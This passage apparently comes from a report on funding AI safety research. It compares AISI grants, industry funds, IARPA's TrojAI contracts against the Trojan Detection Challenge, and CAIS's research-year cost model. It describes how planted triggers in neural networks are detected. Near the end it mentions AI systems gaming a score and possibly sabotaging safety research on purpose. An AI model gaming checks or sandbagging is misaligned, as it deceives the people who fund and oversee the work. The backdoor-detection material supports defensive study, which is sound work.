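| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems | Economic theory |
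| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Making the results of training more predictable | Physics and the theory of neural networks |
| Linglong Kong | Correcting misbehaviour that develops after training | Statistics |
| Bei Jiang | Estimating how often rare failures occur | Statistics |

The first two projects went to people already working on AI safety, and Van Roy had studied closely related questions. The other five were led by people known for work in other subjects. The sample is small and probably flattering, because AISI picked three of the eight to show the range of what it had funded, and the rest come from announcements by Stanford MS&E (*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*), the German ELLIS Institute and the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026). A reliable count would require comparing every grantee's earlier papers with their new project.

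Most of the newcomers already had a method to apply. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, had developed a way of training neural networks, and the grant pays to test it on larger models. Jiang plans to use statistical tools that other fields apply to rare events. Funding researchers to use methods they already know on a new problem is probably the cheapest way to redirect research. But it can be hard to tell whether the grant has changed their work or only relabelled it. Silverstein, for example, might well have tested her method on larger models anyway if she could have found the computing time.

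If newcomers led five-eighths of all the projects, the fund paid about $960,000 per newcomer-led project. That is 14 times the $68,500 that each career move after the ELK contest would have cost on the most generous assumptions. But the ELK contest paid for a few weeks of each entrant's work, while the ELLIS Institute's grant alone supports five full-time researchers for two years. The Canadian grants are smaller, at $165,000 each for one year, with an optional second year.

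The five criteria in AISI's guidance did not include whether applicants would do the research without the money. But another AISI programme, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This condition is sensible, but any applicant can claim to meet it.

The Alignment Project could produce much better evidence because AISI turned down 41 of the 101 groups it had shortlisted. In a few years, AISI could check how many of those 41 did the research anyway. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money would not affect how AISI chose projects and would only allow more of the vetted ones to go ahead. At £450,000 each, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 extra projects. If those were the lowest-ranked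 of the 60 funded, their researchers should be fairly similar to the best of the rejected ones, which would make the comparison easier to interpret.

Some results have already appeared. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a September paper on a stage of training meant to improve models' behaviour, acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). When two funders support a paper, neither can easily tell whether the paper would have existed without its money.

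### A second round that has not opened

In February 2026 the UK government said that the fund's second round was due to open that summer. *Our priority research areas*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), also told applicants to expect one. The fund's main page, *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and that AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. No second round appears to have opened by early October.

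This is awkward for anyone who planned a project around it. It also weakens the threat of losing the next grant, which makes researchers deliver in Maurer and Scotchmer's model. AISI relies less on this threat because it pays monthly against milestones.

Other grant programmes have been similarly unsettled. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024.

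Four AI companies and several charities set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took over managing it after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it would close. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that together received over $5 million. Several recipients, including Apollo Research and FAR.AI, were already AI safety organisations. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that remove urgent obstacles to progress, which would bring the fund closer to buying research than to building up a field.

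### Paying contractors to find hidden triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge offered prizes for detecting backdoors in neural networks. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had been paying contractors to work on the same problem since 2020 through its TrojAI programme. Together, the two provide the closest thing to a direct comparison between a contract and a small prize in AI safety.

In 2019 the US Army Research Office, IARPA's partner, called for proposals for a two-year effort in which several contractors would work as one team. It promised to give applicants invited to submit full proposals each other's contact details and concept papers, without the budgets, so that they could work together. Prize contestants would normally keep such plans from each other.

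IARPA extended the programme in 2022, and it lasted about five years. By its later stages it had four lead contractors, which also paid university researchers. One team consisted of the research institute SRI International, Boston University and Stony Brook University.

Like DARPA's competitions, TrojAI tested its teams against each other. Government testers planted triggers in collections of AI models and kept some of the models secret. The contractors submitted detectors, which the testers ran on the secret models. The programme began with image-recognition models and expanded to language, game-playing and cyber security. It added large language models after Meta released its first LLaMA models in 2023, because researchers could download and inspect them.

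*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to detect a trigger. One looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a network, without running it, which is quick and works best on small models. The other reconstructs the trigger from the network's behaviour. It needs much more computing power but did best in the later tests, as the models got larger.

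The teams also found that ordinary models can have backdoors that nobody planted. A model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this. In a contest that scored only planted triggers, such a discovery would have counted as a false alarm.

The programme did not achieve everything IARPA wanted. IARPA's *TrojAI SlickSheet* (2024) gives the aim as software that could detect these triggers quickly and accurately before anyone used a model. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem for which the usual methods are obsolete, and say that nobody can be certain of removing a trigger completely without damaging the model. Reese, who managed the programme, had sounded more hopeful in an interview with AFCEA, a military technology association. He said that training a smaller model to imitate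 the affected one removed some triggers fairly reliably, and he hoped the research would lead to antivirus software for AI models.

The table compares TrojAI with the contest, using an estimated cost for TrojAI. Reese and colleagues list about 33 authors from the contractors' teams. If a third of them worked on it full-time at any one time, and each cost as much as a doctoral student in MIT's computer science department, TrojAI would have cost about $6.6 million over five years. The true cost is probably higher, since companies charge more than a doctoral student costs and the estimate leaves out testing.

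| | Trojan Detection Challenge | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $50,000 in prizes in 2022 and $30,000 in 2023 | Perhaps $7 million or more |
| Length | A few months each time | About five years |
| Who could take part | Anyone | Four main contractors and their partners, plus anyone on an unpaid public leaderboard |
| AI systems covered | Image recognition, then language models | Image recognition, language, game-playing, cyber security and large language models |
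| Main output | Detectors, and evidence that finding planted triggers in language models is hard | Two families of detectors, partial methods of removal, and public test data |

TrojAI cost perhaps 100 times as much as one year's contest, and the value of its results is hard to compare with the contest's. Its teams had time to learn that a detector built for images often fails on language and to adapt it, and they could report what did not work. A contestant who discovered the same thing in the third month would have had a poor score and little reason to write it up. Even so, a funder with $50,000 got a useful warning about language models from the 2023 contest, probably for less than IARPA spent on TrojAI in a month.

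Contracts, too, can pay people for what they were already doing. Xiangyu Zhang and Shiqing Ma, who worked on TrojAI at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, had helped publish a well-known trojan attack in 2018. Michael Mahoney of the International Computer Science Institute is a better example of redirection. He had studied the statistics of neural networks for other reasons, and his team applied that work to finding triggers.

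About 36 of the people who wrote the report came from the government and laboratory teams that built and ran the tests, slightly more than came from the contractors. Some of these tests were open to anyone. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* says the programme's data were open to all researchers, and outsiders could try their own detectors on a public leaderboard. Researchers around the world used the data, but Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped for more involvement.

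TrojAI's leaderboard offered outsiders little besides a ranking, whereas NIST could offer cryptographers the chance to write a standard. A $20,000 annual prize and a deadline tied to a conference might have attracted more outsiders, and would have cost very little compared with the tests IARPA had already paid for.

### Measuring a prize in research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a model that compares the Trojan Detection Challenge with other ways to spend money on AI safety. It measures each in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of research done today by a scientist of average ability at the peak of their career. The research is on a subject as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI models with misleading inputs.

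To find how many QARYs somebody produces in a given year, CAIS multiplies

time spent on research × role × ability × relevance × productivity × discount for delay × chance of still working in AI.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adds up the quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) a person produces over 60 years, then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme. In a simple example from CAIS, 100 average researchers each move 1% of their time to a relevant subject for 60 years. Each adds 0.6 QARYs, for a total of 60. If the programme cost $100,000, it produced 600 QARYs per $1 million.

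The table gives the model's main results. The power-seeking prize is hypothetical, and so are the last two rows, in which CAIS simply hires someone to study backdoors.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Prize for making AI less inclined to seek power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
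| One research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

By these figures, the prize is more than twice as cost-effective as the scientist. CAIS ran the contest itself, but it offered the figures as a starting point for discussion, published the code, and warned that a low score was not a reason to drop a programme.

### Where the prize's lead comes from

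CAIS rates backdoor research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It assumes that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who enter the contest would otherwise have spent half of their later research on backdoors and the other half on subjects with a relevance of 0.1. The average relevance of their work without the contest is therefore

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

CAIS then assumes that the contest moves 2% of their later research to backdoors, which raises the average to

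0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.15.

Half of that 2% would have been about backdoors anyway, so the real change is one percentage point. Engineers who enter do not change what they work on.

This assumption is modest for any one person, but it is easier to judge as a number of people. CAIS estimates that the contest cost about $300 per participant, which implies just over 200 participants. If 2% switched completely and half of those would have studied backdoors anyway, the contest would draw roughly two people into the subject for the rest of their careers, at about $30,000 each. The engineers lower that number further. Given what happened to some of the ELK winners, two is possible but can't be relied on.

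The prize would no longer beat the scientist if its benefit were 56% smaller than CAIS estimates, because 44% of 390 is about 170. If all the benefit came from later research, the two would break even at a shift of 0.9% instead of 2%. The break-even shift is slightly lower because some of the benefit comes from work during the contest. The result therefore depends on whether the contest permanently recruits two researchers or one.

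A follow-up of a single contest could not settle that. Even if CAIS traced the publications of all 200 entrants and 200 similar researchers, a difference of one or two people could easily be due to chance, so it would have to combine the records of many contests. CAIS acknowledged that its own method, asking practitioners for their impressions, was not robust, and recommended that future assessments compare entrants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

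CAIS also measures the two options over different periods. It counts the contest's effect for up to 60 years after a few weeks or months of work, but assumes that the scientist, after a whole year on backdoors, loses interest in them as soon as the money runs out. If the scientist stayed with the subject and somebody else paid, the second year would add about 67 QARYs and the third about 54, using CAIS's 20% annual discount. Funding the scientist would match the prize if they stayed for a little less than two extra years. The scientist might leave at once, since the redirection in Myers's data faded at about the time the grants ended. But those grants lasted several years, and if they did not permanently change what people researched, a contest is even less likely to.

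The comparison is less fair to the option of funding a doctoral student. The model values a student's research at a tenth of a scientist's, and the same person's work after graduation at about two-thirds. Because it assumes the benefit stops when the funding does, it leaves out the funded student's career after graduation, while fully counting the later careers of students who enter the contest. On the other hand, $250,000 for five years is $50,000 a year, well below the full cost at MIT, which favors the doctoral student option.

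CAIS may have been optimistic about the cost of the contest as well. Its $65,000 budget leaves $15,000 for everything except the awards. If the total reached $155,000, the prize would produce no more QARYs per dollar than the scientist, and at the $500,000 that English gave as the possible cost of a $50,000 award, it would produce only 52 QARYs per $1 million. English was talking about prizes that need a lot of publicity. A contest attached to an existing conference should cost much less, but some of the saving comes from researchers organising it for little or no pay.

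### Which inputs are guesses

CAIS knew roughly what its programmes cost and how many people they attracted, but nearly everything else was judgement. It treated one professor as worth ten scientists or 100 doctoral students, and assumed that the scientist it might hire had ten times the ability of the average contestant. It described its method for estimating how prize money affects the number of entrants as very informal.

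The relevance scores affect the results most. The hypothetical prize for making AI less inclined to seek power gets 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, 25 times as many as the backdoor prize, although it offers less money and assumes no better contestants. The difference arises mainly because CAIS rates power-seeking as 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and backdoors as ten times as relevant. CAIS says that two plausible views about relevance could change a result by a factor of more than 1,000, so a ratio of 390 to 170 looks unimportant.

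The comparison also depends on the discount rate. CAIS values research a year from now 20% less than research today, because early work can do more to shape a young field, but it also considers a 30% discount plausible. At 30%, the prize would lose much more of its value than the scientist, whose work all happens in the first year. The prize's advantage would fall from 2.3 times to perhaps 1.5 times.

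The strangest result is the estimate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million for the social event. CAIS's rough count of attendees included people who stayed for more than five minutes. The model assumes about 300 of them, and its estimate works out to an extra half a QARY each. A reader who went through the code was surprised that a single event could have such a large effect, and thought that CAIS might have used inconsistent attendance figures. The estimate is so high partly because the event cost only about $15 per attendee. CAIS recognised that a funder could not spend $1 million on such events and expect 29,000 QARYs, since there are only so many conferences and people to invite.

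CAIS thinks that professors made up a larger share of workshop participants than of the contest's entrants, and one professor can influence many students. The workshop result depends on the guess that a professor is worth ten scientists, but it supports paying for meetings where researchers from other fields can find collaborators. In CAIS's model, cutting $75,000 in awards from the workshop reduced its benefit by less than a third and its cost by more than two-thirds.

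### Buying the work from AI systems

A funder can now get some safety research done without persuading anyone to switch fields. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* discloses that its researchers used AI, under their supervision, for "research, ideation, and execution of experiments", and also to draft parts of the paper. AISI's grant therefore already pays partly for work done by AI. A funder could go further and hire one person to supervise AI systems that do most of the work.

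Using an AI system is a closer substitute for a prize than for a grant. An AI system can try hundreds of solutions if it has a clear goal and an automatic way to check each attempt, and prizes also work best under these conditions. A foundation considering a contest to find triggers in 100 neural networks could first give the task to an AI system. If the system finds 60 triggers for $2,000 in fees, the foundation could offer the prize only to entrants who find more than 60.

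The fees can be a small part of the cost. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Claude Code, the fees were about $120, but the expert's week of checking would have cost $6,700 to $9,600 at an industry researcher's salary. Including both, each of the 33 correct repairs would have cost $200 to $300. For $50,000, the sponsor could buy five to seven such weeks.

Research without a reliable test would be harder to check. An AI system that works towards a score may find a way to raise it without solving the problem, as human contestants do, and can make far more attempts. An AI system can also write a plausible paper on why models mislead people, but a funder would still need an expert to judge whether the paper is right. In research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, a model that had learned to hide its aims might also do the work badly on purpose.

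Buying the work also doesn't add anyone to the field, so it doesn't help a foundation that wants more people who can judge alignment research. AI tools could help indirectly by making it faster for researchers to change subject. If an AI tutor cut the database professor's two months of learning to two weeks, the contest entry would take six weeks instead of three months. The professor's time would then cost half as much, but that is still nine times the expected winnings.

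A doctoral student in databases is a more likely recruit. At MIT's stipend, the same six weeks would cost about $6,400. If AI tools also halved the work on the entry, the cost would fall to about $4,300, the same as for a student who already studies backdoors. The prospect of a publishable paper could then make entering worthwhile, at least until other students notice that entering has become easier and join in, lowering the odds of winning.
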